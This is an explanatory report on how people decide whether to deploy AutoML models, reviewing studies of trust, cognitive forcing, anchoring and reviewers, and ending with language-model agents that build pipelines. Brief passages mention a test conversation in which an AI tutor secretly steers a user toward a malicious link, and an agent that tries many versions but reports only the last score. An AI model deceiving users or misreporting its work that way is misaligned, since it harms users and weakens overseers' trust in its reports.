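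At the phone company, two people could separately write down which columns should matter most and in which direction, before either of them opens a chart. Naqvi and colleagues suggest something similar for reading the charts, with team members recording their interpretations independently before they discuss them. The pair then compares the notes with the charts and decides what to check:

| Column | Expected | Chart | Check and result |
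|---|---|---|---|
| Retention discount | Minor | By far the most important | Staff fill it in after the customer calls to cancel, so the column has to go |
| Monthly charge | Higher charges raise the risk | The highest charges lower it | These are mostly family plans, and the raw data show that few families leave, so the column can stay |
| Support calls | More calls raise the risk | As expected, and the most important | The count includes the cancellation call, so someone has to recalculate it |

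The pair should check when and how the values in the most important columns enter the table, even when the chart matches their expectations, because otherwise they would miss the support calls. Retraining the model without a column is not enough, since the score will fall whether the column leaks or is a useful and legitimate predictor.

An unexpected result is a reason to check the model but not to reject it. Some experts in the 2026 study relied so heavily on their first impressions that they stopped consulting the charts, and writing expectations down could make people cling to them even more. A team that already runs a planted-fault test can test for this by adding sound models with surprising charts, such as the one for the monthly charge, and checking whether analysts who wrote down their expectations reject more of these models than those who did not.

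## Deciding whether to deploy or override the model

After inspecting the candidates, a team has to decide whether to deploy the tool's first choice, pick another candidate, edit the pipeline or reject all the candidates. Three studies of AutoML tools asked people whether they would deploy a model, or how confident they would be in deploying it. None of the three included a model that the researchers knew to be unfit for use, so the studies show how willing people are to use AutoML's models but not how well people choose between good and bad ones.

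### The same four models with an extra display

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, began by watching four graduate students use commercial tools from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O. All four had trouble understanding what the tools were doing, and one said, "I have no idea what was done to the data." The researchers then designed two displays. One showed charts of the values in each input column, with written explanations. The other was a diagram of how the tool had created new columns from the old ones.

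They tested the displays on 20 students with some experience of machine learning. The students read packets of screenshots from IBM's AutoAI rather than running the tool themselves. AutoAI had built four pipelines for deciding on loan applications. Each student reviewed a plain packet and a fuller one, in random order. The fuller packet added the charts for ten students and the diagram for the other ten. Both packets included performance metrics, a table of right and wrong predictions, and a feature-importance chart.

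| | Plain packet | Fuller packet |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Understanding of the tool, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the four models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

At least 13 students must have rejected all four models in the plain packet and accepted one of the same models in the fuller packet. They may have been too cautious with the plain packet or too trusting with the fuller one. Both decisions could also have been sensible, since it is reasonable to refuse a lending model until you know more about the data.

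Including a faulty model would have helped to show whether the extra display improved students' decisions. If the display raised approval from 15% to 80% for both sound and faulty models, students would be more willing to deploy but no better at choosing. If approval rose to 80% for sound models but stayed at 15% for faulty ones, the display would be very useful. The results fit either case, so they show that students trusted the model more, but not whether that trust was better placed.

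The students could also compare the packets and probably guess which one the researchers expected them to prefer. In the Aalto trial of hospital forecasts, where each person saw only one version, explanations barely changed stated trust.

The same students sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information or a function, by how important each item was for trusting a tool. They ranked evaluation metrics first, charts of model performance second, and how the tool had split the data 24th, although a score means little without a suitable split.

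Students ranked knowing how the tool engineered new columns 25th, yet nine of the ten students who saw the diagram of this process would deploy a model. Seven of the ten who saw the data charts would do so, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People's rankings may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades them. The students who did the ranking were also new to the tool, and some expected their priorities to change as they used it.

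### Better models and lower confidence

One of these students pointed out that people can trust an AutoML tool while refusing to deploy a particular model from it. A later experiment with professionals found a similar split. Wang, Andres and colleagues (*AutoDS*, 2021) gave 30 data scientists at a large technology company up to 30 minutes to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients. A randomly chosen half used AutoDS, a prototype that builds and ranks candidate models and can export the code. The other half wrote Python in a notebook that already outlined the steps.

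| | AutoDS (15 people) | Notebook (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899, counting only the 8 people without errors |
| People who made an error | 0 | 7 |
| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The people using AutoDS had better scores and fewer errors but were less confident. Both differences in the averages were statistically significant.

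The comparison of errors needs some care because AutoDS split the data and calculated the scores automatically, so its users had little opportunity to make two common mistakes. These were forgetting to split the data, which produces a falsely high score, and reporting a metric other than the one requested, which doesn't make the model itself any worse. Preventing these mistakes is still a real benefit of automation.

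The 0.02 gap in AUC is small, and some of it may not be real. AutoDS users could choose among up to eight scored candidates, while notebook users tried about three on average. With only 303 patients, picking the best of more scores could have inflated the AutoDS result. On the other hand, leaving out the seven people who made errors may have made the notebook group's result look better than it was.

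An average confidence of 2.4 could be reasonable for a medical model based on so few patients. But there was at least as much reason to be cautious about the notebook models, and the notebook group's average of 3.3 appears to include the people who had made errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing the code made people feel personally invested in the result. AutoDS users also had more alternatives to compare and often wondered why the tool had made its choices.

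The participants' average trust in automated data science nevertheless rose from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5 after they used the tool, and all 15 wanted to adopt it for their daily work. They made no real deployment decisions, so the experiment can't show that they would have rejected good models. But it does show that people can be least confident where they have made the fewest mistakes, so a company that chose models based on people's confidence in them could end up using the worse ones.

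Distrusting an accurate model can make people's decisions less accurate. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a model that was 90% accurate were right 76% of the time. They would have been right about 89% of the time if they had always followed it. People are generally poor at detecting lies, so they had little to add to the model's predictions, but a data scientist who knows how staff filled in a table may have much more to add.

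People can also keep distrusting a model after its fault has been fixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes algorithm aversion as giving less weight to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the human alternative. At the phone company, a manager who remembers the leaking discount field might reject the repaired model for this reason.

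### Experience and the decision to deploy

It is unclear whether novices trust AutoML more or less than experienced users. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, tested NovaClass, a prototype for building text classifiers, with 16 people who had trained a model before and 8 who had not. On a combined scale of trust and understanding, the median was 4.05 out of 5 for experienced users and 3.64 for novices, a statistically significant difference.

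Thys and colleagues conclude that experienced users reported more trust and understanding than novices. However, the groups differed significantly only on individual questions about understanding. The largest gap was in understanding the evaluation metrics, where the median was 5 for experienced users and 2.5 for novices. The novices may have trusted the tool about as much as the experienced users while understanding it less.

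Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, found the opposite tendency in a study of ten novices and ten experts. The novices seemed more willing to trust the tool, but answers to the trust questions were not very consistent. The novices also rated its explanations more highly, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Neither study tested which group was better at rejecting a faulty model.

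Seventeen of the 24 people in the NovaClass study said they would deploy the models they had trained. The most common reason, which ten people gave, was high accuracy or a high F1 score. One experienced user said they would deploy because the model had not labeled any fake news articles as real, so the worst kind of mistake seemed unlikely.

The seven who refused mostly complained that they couldn't see how the tool or the model worked. One didn't know whether the test data were biased towards the training data. This is a good reason to hesitate, and it concerns the data split, which the students in the card-sorting exercise had ranked near the bottom.

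In another task, participants had to diagnose a dataset in which some labels were much more common than others. Seventeen of the 24 found the problem, though these were not necessarily the same 17 who would deploy the model. This imbalance can make accuracy misleading. If 95% of articles are genuine, a model that labels every article genuine is 95% accurate but detects no fake news.

### When people change the tool's choice

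Instead of accepting or rejecting the tool's first choice, users may override it by choosing a different candidate or editing the pipeline. Seven of the 15 AutoDS users submitted a model that scored below the best one available. Wang and colleagues believe some of them stayed with an earlier candidate because they had already put time into it. That would be a poor reason, although choosing a lower-scoring model does little harm when the difference in scores is mostly noise.

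Seven users also edited the code that AutoDS generated. Two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models, and three abandoned their changes. Some edits were made to test whether the score would change as expected, so a lower score didn't always mean the edit had failed. Seven users are far too few to show whether editing generally helps.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned AutoML users to keep or edit a pipeline and then compared the results. The closest recent evidence comes from a competition in October 2025, in which 29 teams had ten days to work on 17 prediction problems with any AI tools they liked. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that got worse results when they accepted AI-generated pipelines uncritically. Some teams chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because a gap between validation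 and test scores suggested overfitting.

These overrides may well have helped, but the evidence comes mainly from the teams' own reports. Teams could make up to 100 submissions per problem, so any team that used the test scores to guide its choices was partly selecting its model on the test data. The organisers had also designed synthetic data to make standard pipelines do badly, which gave people more room to improve on automation than they might have elsewhere.

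Three AI tools working alone, with ten minutes per problem, would have ranked 9th to 11th, above the median team but well below the best. The median was low partly because teams scored zero on any problem they skipped, so the ranking can't show how often human changes made a result worse.

Researchers in business forecasting have studied overrides for longer. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Siemsen and colleagues, 2018), a study of almost 700 people, found that people chose models about as well as a standard selection algorithm, or better, and were good at avoiding the worst ones. *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models* (De Baets and Harvey, 2020) found that forecasts from the models people chose were more accurate than an average of all the models' forecasts. People chose better when the models differed more in quality and the data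 were less noisy. Choosing among the top models on an AutoML leaderboard is often harder, because they may be nearly equal in quality.

Editing a forecast is riskier than choosing between models. According to *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in OTexts' forecasting textbook, changes help most when people have important information that the model lacks. Small changes tend to reduce accuracy, and people often see patterns in noise. At the phone company, news that a competitor will cut its prices next month could justify an override, but a feeling that a few risk scores look low would not.

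*Human judgment*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, cites experiments in which people accepted software's forecasts more readily if they could select the model themselves. Letting people choose might reduce unwarranted distrust of AutoML, but it could also make them more attached to a bad model.

### How much checking is worth doing

How much a team should check depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is bad, meaning worse than whatever the company would use instead. Let $C_D$ be the cost of deploying a bad model and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a good one. The expected cost of deploying without a check is $pC_D$, and the expected cost of rejecting without a check is $(1-p)C_R$. Deploying is therefore the cheaper option when

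$$p < \frac{C_R}{C_D + C_R}$$

A check costs $k$, catches a share $s$ of bad models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good ones. If the company rejects every flagged model and deploys the others, the expected cost is

$$k + p(1-s)C_D + (1-p)fC_R$$

Suppose the phone company has repaired its model. One in five of its earlier AutoML models turned out to be bad, so it sets $p$, the chance that this one is bad, at 20%. Deploying a bad model would waste $120,000 on offers to the wrong customers, and rejecting a good one would cost $80,000 in extra work and lost customers. Without any check, the company should deploy, because 20% is below the break-even chance of 40%.

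Two checks are available. For $1,000, an analyst can ask staff when they fill in the most important columns. This check catches 70% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. For another $3,000, an outside reviewer can examine any model that passes. The reviewer catches 60% of the remaining bad models and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining good ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if a bad deployment costs ten times as much, perhaps because the company would owe its customers compensation.

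| Policy | Expected cost if a bad deployment costs $120,000 | Expected cost if it costs $1,200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy without checking | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| Reject without checking | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Make the first check, deploy if the model passes | $11,400 | $76,200 |
| Make both checks, deploy if the model passes both | $12,580 | $38,500 |

With the lower cost, the first check more than halves the expected loss, but adding the second raises it slightly. The reviewer would catch some bad models, but paying the fee and wrongly rejecting good models would cost more than this saves.

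With the higher cost, the break-even chance of a bad model is now 6.3%. Passing the first check lowers the chance from 20% to 7.3%, so the first check alone does not justify deployment and the company should still reject the model. Passing both checks lowers the chance to 3.2%, which makes deployment worthwhile.

The estimate of $p$ can be rough, because at the lower cost the first check is better than deploying or rejecting the model unchecked whenever $p$ is between about 6% and 67%. The check's accuracy also matters. If people approve good and bad models equally often after seeing a new display, their approval leaves $p$ at 20%, however confident they feel.

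The calculation counts every flagged model as rejected, but a team can often investigate the flag or repair the model. This makes false alarms less harmful and further checks more worthwhile. The company could also limit the harm from a bad deployment by trying the model on a small group of customers first, though it would need 90 days to see who cancelled.

### Signs of a wrong decision

The signs below come from the studies above and from the cost calculation. Nobody has tested them as a checklist, and each can have an innocent explanation, so the last column suggests what to check.

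| Sign | Possible error | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A high score is the only reason for deploying | Deploying a bad model | How the tool split the data, and which costly mistakes the score hides |
| A new chart wins people over, but nobody can name a fault it would reveal | Deploying a bad model | Whether the chart would look different if the model were faulty |
| The reviewer objects to automation but can't name a fault | Rejecting a good model | What evidence would change the reviewer's mind, and what it would cost |
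| The new model has to meet a standard that the current one never met | Rejecting a good model | How both models score on the same test rows |
| An old failure decides the matter after the team has fixed its cause | Rejecting a good model | How the tool's later models have performed |
| Someone prefers a lower-scoring candidate after spending hours on it | A harmful override | Whether the gap is larger than noise, and whether a colleague would choose the same model |

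Teams are more likely to discover that they deployed a bad model than that they rejected a good one. A bad model in use eventually causes complaints or losses, but a rejected model leaves no record of how it would have performed. To check a rejected model, the team can run it in the background without acting on its predictions, where this is safe and affordable.

The same approach can test overrides. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, keeps both the machine's forecast and the version a person has adjusted, then compares their errors on the same cases. Before the outcomes are known, an AutoML team could save both the tool's first choice and the model the team deployed instead, then score both later. The team should be careful about ranking reviewers on the results, because the person whose overrides look worst may have had the hardest projects.

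## Interventions that make people judge before they accept

A team can reduce wrong decisions by changing how people decide, as well as what evidence they see. One such method, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer first or wait. Medicine has long used such steps, including checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a requirement that doctors explicitly rule out an alternative. The experiments below applied similar ideas to AI advice about meals, school grades, mazes and quiz questions, so their lessons for AutoML are inferences.

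### Answering first, waiting and asking

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in each round of 12 scored questions it was wrong three times because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate.

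In the first design, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The second delayed the suggestion for 30 seconds while displaying a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some other rounds showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others offered no AI.

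| Average results | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient and the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The three forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people using them gave more right answers (by 0.66 standard deviations) and followed the AI less (by 0.36). But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment is no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait.

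Overall accuracy hardly changed, which means that forcing must have cost some right answers when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions, against a rise of 19 points when the AI was wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, forcing raises the number of right answers when

$$19p > 5(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.21$$

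The same calculation for the complete answer, including the replacement, gives a break-even point of about 44%. Both figures come from rounded averages and are very rough. Still, a step that helps people who use a poor tool can hurt people who use a good one, unless accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

The forcing designs had modest drawbacks. Waiting added six minutes over 12 questions. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but people found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who caught more of the AI's errors tended to trust and like the system less, which could be a reasonable response.

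They report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited most, and worry that forcing could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The share who found the complete answer rose more in the first group, from 2% to 11%, than in the second, from 3% to 6%. Trust and liking fell only in the first group.

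Later research offers only limited confirmation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. The review lists cognitive forcing as helpful based on one study, and second opinions based on two. Twenty of the studies used people without relevant expertise. Most also measured reliance by having all participants answer before they saw the system's advice, so any other intervention had to improve on the effect of answering first.

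### Extra time and the dispute over anchoring

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute anchoring partly to a lack of time. In their account, people start from the AI's answer and adjust until they reach something plausible, so more time should let them adjust further.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted rejection rate rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

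A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving participants more time where it was expected to help most. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a real chance of correcting it. Some got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
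|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 or 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 or 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference here. When the AI was wrong and unsure, people's accuracy improved only if the screen also showed that its confidence was low. No group saw that label without the changed timing, so the label alone may explain the whole improvement. The label may not help in every setting, since the review by Raees and Papangelis lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect.

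Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long, unexplained pauses also made the AI look worse than it was. People who got no label, only more time on cases where the AI had low confidence, agreed with its confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the constant and random groups.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, disputes the whole interpretation. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and had chosen training examples that matched that figure, but in the second experiment the AI was right about 60% of the time. Collins argues that participants who believed what they were told and shown had good reason to follow the AI, and that using information that turns out to be misleading isn't a bias.

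The researchers' own model helps to show what is at stake:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid D, A)}{P(\text{fail} \mid D, A)} = \left(\frac{P(D \mid \text{pass})}{P(D \mid \text{fail})}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(A \mid \text{fail})}\right)^{\beta} \left(\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $D$ is the student's record and $A$ is the AI's prediction. The last ratio is the odds before seeing either. For an unbiased person, all three exponents are 1, and anchoring means a $\beta$ above 1.

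Suppose passes and failures are equally common, the record favours a fail by three to one, and the AI predicts a pass. Someone who believes the AI is right 85% of the time gives its prediction a ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. The odds of a pass are then 5.7/3, or 1.9, so the unbiased choice is to follow the AI. If the AI's true accuracy is 60%, the ratio is only 1.5 and the odds are 0.5, so the unbiased choice is to predict a fail. A researcher who uses the 60% figure would need a $\beta$ of more than 2.7 to explain why this person followed the AI, even though the person's $\beta$ is 1.

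Both readings allow extra time to help, because people can use it either to adjust or to find evidence against the AI. The first experiment therefore can't settle the matter. Other tests could:

| Test | If people anchor on the AI's answer | If people treat it as information |
|---|---|---|
| Tell them its true accuracy | Wrong advice keeps some excess pull | They follow it only as far as its accuracy justifies |
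| Show a random answer and say that it is random | It still pulls their judgement | They ignore it |
| Show the same advice before or after they study the case | Advice seen first pulls harder | The order makes no difference |

Some evidence on the third test supports the anchoring explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. But deciding first also makes people study the case, which could explain the result without anchoring.

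Collins also points out that groups in the second experiment that followed wrong advice less often also tended to follow right advice less often. He suspects that if the AI had really been 85% accurate, the main problem would have been people ignoring it. In support, he cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, except on creative tasks. He also reanalysed an experiment in which people could alter an algorithm's forecasts. Allowing small adjustments made no difference to accuracy on average, but people who could change ten forecasts freely made them less accurate.

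Collins has the stronger case against calling the effect anchoring, since a measure of agreement can't identify anchoring when researchers have misinformed people about accuracy. That doesn't rule out anchoring, and he accepts that the time effect could fit an account in which adjusting takes effort. His argument suggests that an AutoML team should correct an inflated leaderboard score, which resembles the false 85% accuracy figure, before adding pauses meant to make analysts doubt it.

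### Making the check worth doing

People may also accept advice because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice in which a person weighs the effort of solving or checking a problem against the benefit of getting it right. Cognitive forcing fits this account because it changes how much effort each option takes.

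They tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit. Others also saw its route, either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Participants could check a highlighted line at a glance, but had to trace written directions step by step.

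Across five studies with 731 people, the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for right answers all affected overreliance. The framework predicted that a readable explanation would help most in a large maze, where solving the problem alone takes the most effort. Checking many other explanations took about as much work as doing the task unaided, which may be why they failed to help.

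A line through a wall is an unmistakable error, but few charts of a predictive model show errors so clearly. For the phone company, the closest equivalent would be to display when staff fill in each column next to the date of the prediction. Users would then see that the retention discount is recorded too late to be used. They could confirm that a sound column is valid just as quickly, so the display could also keep them from doubting a good model needlessly.

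De Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations in 2025 as another form of cognitive forcing. The person sees some of the AI's reasoning and has to work out the rest. Raees and Papangelis place partial explanations among the methods that encourage people to reflect on a decision. An AutoML tool could name the most important column and ask the analyst when its values become available before showing how the model uses it. Partial explanations make checking harder, whereas the maze studies made it easier, so they are worth trying only where the analyst can find out the missing part.

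All of these designs have a limit. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still gives people information about only one option, the machine's recommendation. For example, an analyst who has to wait 30 seconds before seeing the case for the top-ranked model still learns nothing about the second-ranked one.

### Two suggestions or a set of smaller questions

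In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on tasks ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive AI assistant. They tested two kinds of help on the questions about which the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. One group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, rather than only one, with a short explanation of each. Another group saw each question broken into smaller ones and answered those the model was unsure of. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

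| Accuracy of individual answers | No help | Two suggestions | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

With two suggestions, accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers led to overreliance.

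Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The two gains differ by about 12 points, but combining their confidence intervals gives a rough range of −2 to 26, so the difference could be due to chance. The questions the model got wrong were also harder for people working alone, which left less room for any kind of help to work. If overreliance were severe, two suggestions might have made people do worse on those questions, but they did not.

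The smaller questions produced neither this asymmetry nor a significant gain. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of asymmetry to participants not having seen the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer next to each smaller question. Apparently, participants did not see the model's answer to the whole question. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that hiding a model's answers protects people from overreliance.

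However, this method can fail by leaving out the most important question. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Every final answer was wrong in the test questions about deception. An AutoML review with separate questions about missing values, settings and speed could fail in the same way if it has no question about whether the model should be used at all.

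The order of the suggestions may also matter. On some of the hardest questions, people tended to discount the second suggestion even when it was correct. Xu and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the first, but they noticed it while examining individual questions and did not shuffle the order to test it. When a model ranks its answers, people also have a reason to prefer the first.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the strictest forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That requires knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the 2026 study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right and wrong answers about deception. Sending the questions the model was uncertain about to people raised accuracy across all question types by only 0.4 percentage points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. For AutoML, the stakes and the team's record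 of past failures may be better than the tool's confidence for deciding when to use strict forcing.

### Criteria, test data, reviewers and accountability

Other measures change the process around the decision rather than the interface. The simplest is for the team to write down a list of disqualifying faults, along with the minimum score, before the search. Written criteria work like a clinical checklist, and Buçinca and colleagues report evidence from medicine that steps taken at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching people about bias. The benefit is plausible but untested for AutoML. The criteria should also commit the team to accepting a model that meets them unless someone finds a specific fault. Otherwise a sceptic can keep adding requirements after seeing the result.

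A team can also give the test data to someone who isn't building the model. That person scores the chosen model once and reports the result. This prevents the team from checking the test rows repeatedly, and the score no longer comes from people who want the project to succeed. It won't expose a leaking column, though.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If each misses a share $m$ of faults and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

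$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each reviewer misses 40% of faults, two independent reviewers would together miss 16%, two whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would miss 28%, and two who always overlook the same faults would still miss 40%. Adding a second reviewer can also block more sound models. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of them and either can block deployment, two independent reviewers would block 19%.

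Aviation research suggests that the pessimistic end of this range is realistic. In a simulated flight study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation did not report, and as likely to follow its incorrect instructions. Crew members watch the same instruments at the same time, but a reviewer of an AutoML model can work separately. The reviewer should study the data and reach a verdict before seeing the tool's recommendation or the first analyst's opinion.

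Accountability has had mixed results in the same line of research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an experiment with professional pilots, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and others found no significant effect of imposed accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this feeling wasn't randomly assigned, so they may already have been more careful.

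What analysts are held accountable for probably matters too. An analyst who is blamed for every bad model in use, but never hears about the good models that were rejected, has an incentive to reject models. A fairer rule would be to ask analysts for their reasons whether they accept or reject a model.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring, so that the people assigned to oversee them can remain aware of automation bias. After an amendment in July 2026, the article applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

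### The same measures in an AutoML project

The closest test in an AutoML setting is the mortgage experiment's warning about sensitive inputs, which was presented together with a chart. Every other AutoML step in the table is an inference from other tasks or from the statistics.

| Measure | AutoML step | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The analyst judges the target, inputs and data split before the leaderboard opens | Less overreliance with meals, no overall gain |
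| Wait | The analyst makes that judgement while the search is running | As above |
| Give extra time and a reason | The tool asks for a longer review when a score rests on few cases, and says why | Helped with grades when the AI was unsure and wrong |
| Make checking cheaper | The tool shows when staff fill in each column | Cost of checking affected overreliance in mazes |
| Explain in part | The tool names the top column and asks when its values arrive | Proposed as a form of cognitive forcing |
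| Show two options | The tool presents two candidates with the case for each | Clear gain only when the model was right |
| Split the decision | Separate sign-offs for data, split and metric, plus one for the model as a whole | No significant gain with quiz questions |
| Write acceptance criteria | The team fixes the minimum score and the disqualifying faults before the search | Checklists in medicine |
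| Separate the test data | A colleague holds the rows and scores the final model once | Follows from the statistics; effect on bias unknown |
| Add a reviewer | The reviewer reaches a verdict alone, starting from the data | Crews no better than individuals; second opinions helped in two studies |
| Hold people accountable | The analyst explains rejections as well as deployments | Helped in one simulated task, no significant effect with pilots |

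Waiting may suit AutoML better than it suits most AI advice. A search often takes minutes or hours anyway, so an analyst who spends that time examining the data split loses no time. Because the pause has an obvious cause, it should also be less likely to arouse the distrust that Rastogi and colleagues suspected.

A team can check whether one of these measures works by repeating the planted-fault test with and without it on randomly chosen projects.

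## Working with language-model agents that build the pipeline

Conventional AutoML searches a list of algorithms and settings that its developers fixed in advance. A language-model agent takes a request in words, such as "predict which customers will leave", then writes and runs code for each step, reads the output and writes more code. It then describes in prose what it did.

The developers of a conventional tool write the code that trains and scores the candidates. An agent may write new code for each project, so the score can be wrong. An agent can also try dozens of versions, check the score after each one and report only the last. Without a leaderboard, the user can't see how many candidates were tried or judge how much selection may have inflated the result.

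Another risk is that a team can read the agent's description of the pipeline instead of checking the pipeline itself. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that people mistake polished writing for reliable content, since language models often state true and invented things in the same confident tone. They base this on earlier research and did not test it on pipelines. They also point out that a model's output can be partly right, which makes overreliance harder to measure. If an agent chooses a sensible target but splits the data badly, the team should keep the target and fix the split rather than accept or reject the whole pipeline.

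### One error, from the code to the score

Suppose the phone company gives an agent a table of 200 customers, half of whom left, with 2,000 columns of usage data. To keep the model simple, the agent first picks the 20 columns most strongly related to leaving. Using scikit-learn, a popular Python library, it might write:

```python
X20 = SelectKBest(k=20).fit_transform(X, y)
cross_val_score(model, X20, y, cv=5)
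```

The first line picks the columns using all 200 customers, and the second runs five-fold cross-validation on those columns. The 40 customers on which the code scores the model in each round were therefore also used to choose the columns. This still looks like proper validation, because the model trains only on the other 160.

The damage is easiest to see if all 2,000 columns are random noise, so that no model can do better than 50% on new customers. Some columns will still correlate with leaving in these 200 rows by chance. Among the top 1%, the average size of the correlation is about $2.9/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.2. Because the agent used every row to find these columns, the correlation also appears in the rows it holds back for scoring. For a simple model that adds up the 20 columns, with plus or minus signs learned from the training rows, the expected cross-validated accuracy is about

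$$\Phi\left(2.9\sqrt{\frac{20}{200}}\right) \approx 0.82$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,000 customers the figure would be 61%, and with 20,000 it would be 54%, so this error is most dangerous in small tables with many columns.

The user then reads that the model "uses the 20 strongest predictors and reaches 82% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation". That sentence is true. The code also runs without errors, so an agent that only checks whether its code works will find nothing wrong. Setting aside a test set wouldn't help if the agent did it after choosing the columns.

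The correct version makes the selection part of the model:

```python
pipe = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=20), model)
cross_val_score(pipe, X, y, cv=5)
```

Now the code chooses the columns again in each round, from the training rows only, and the expected accuracy is 50%.

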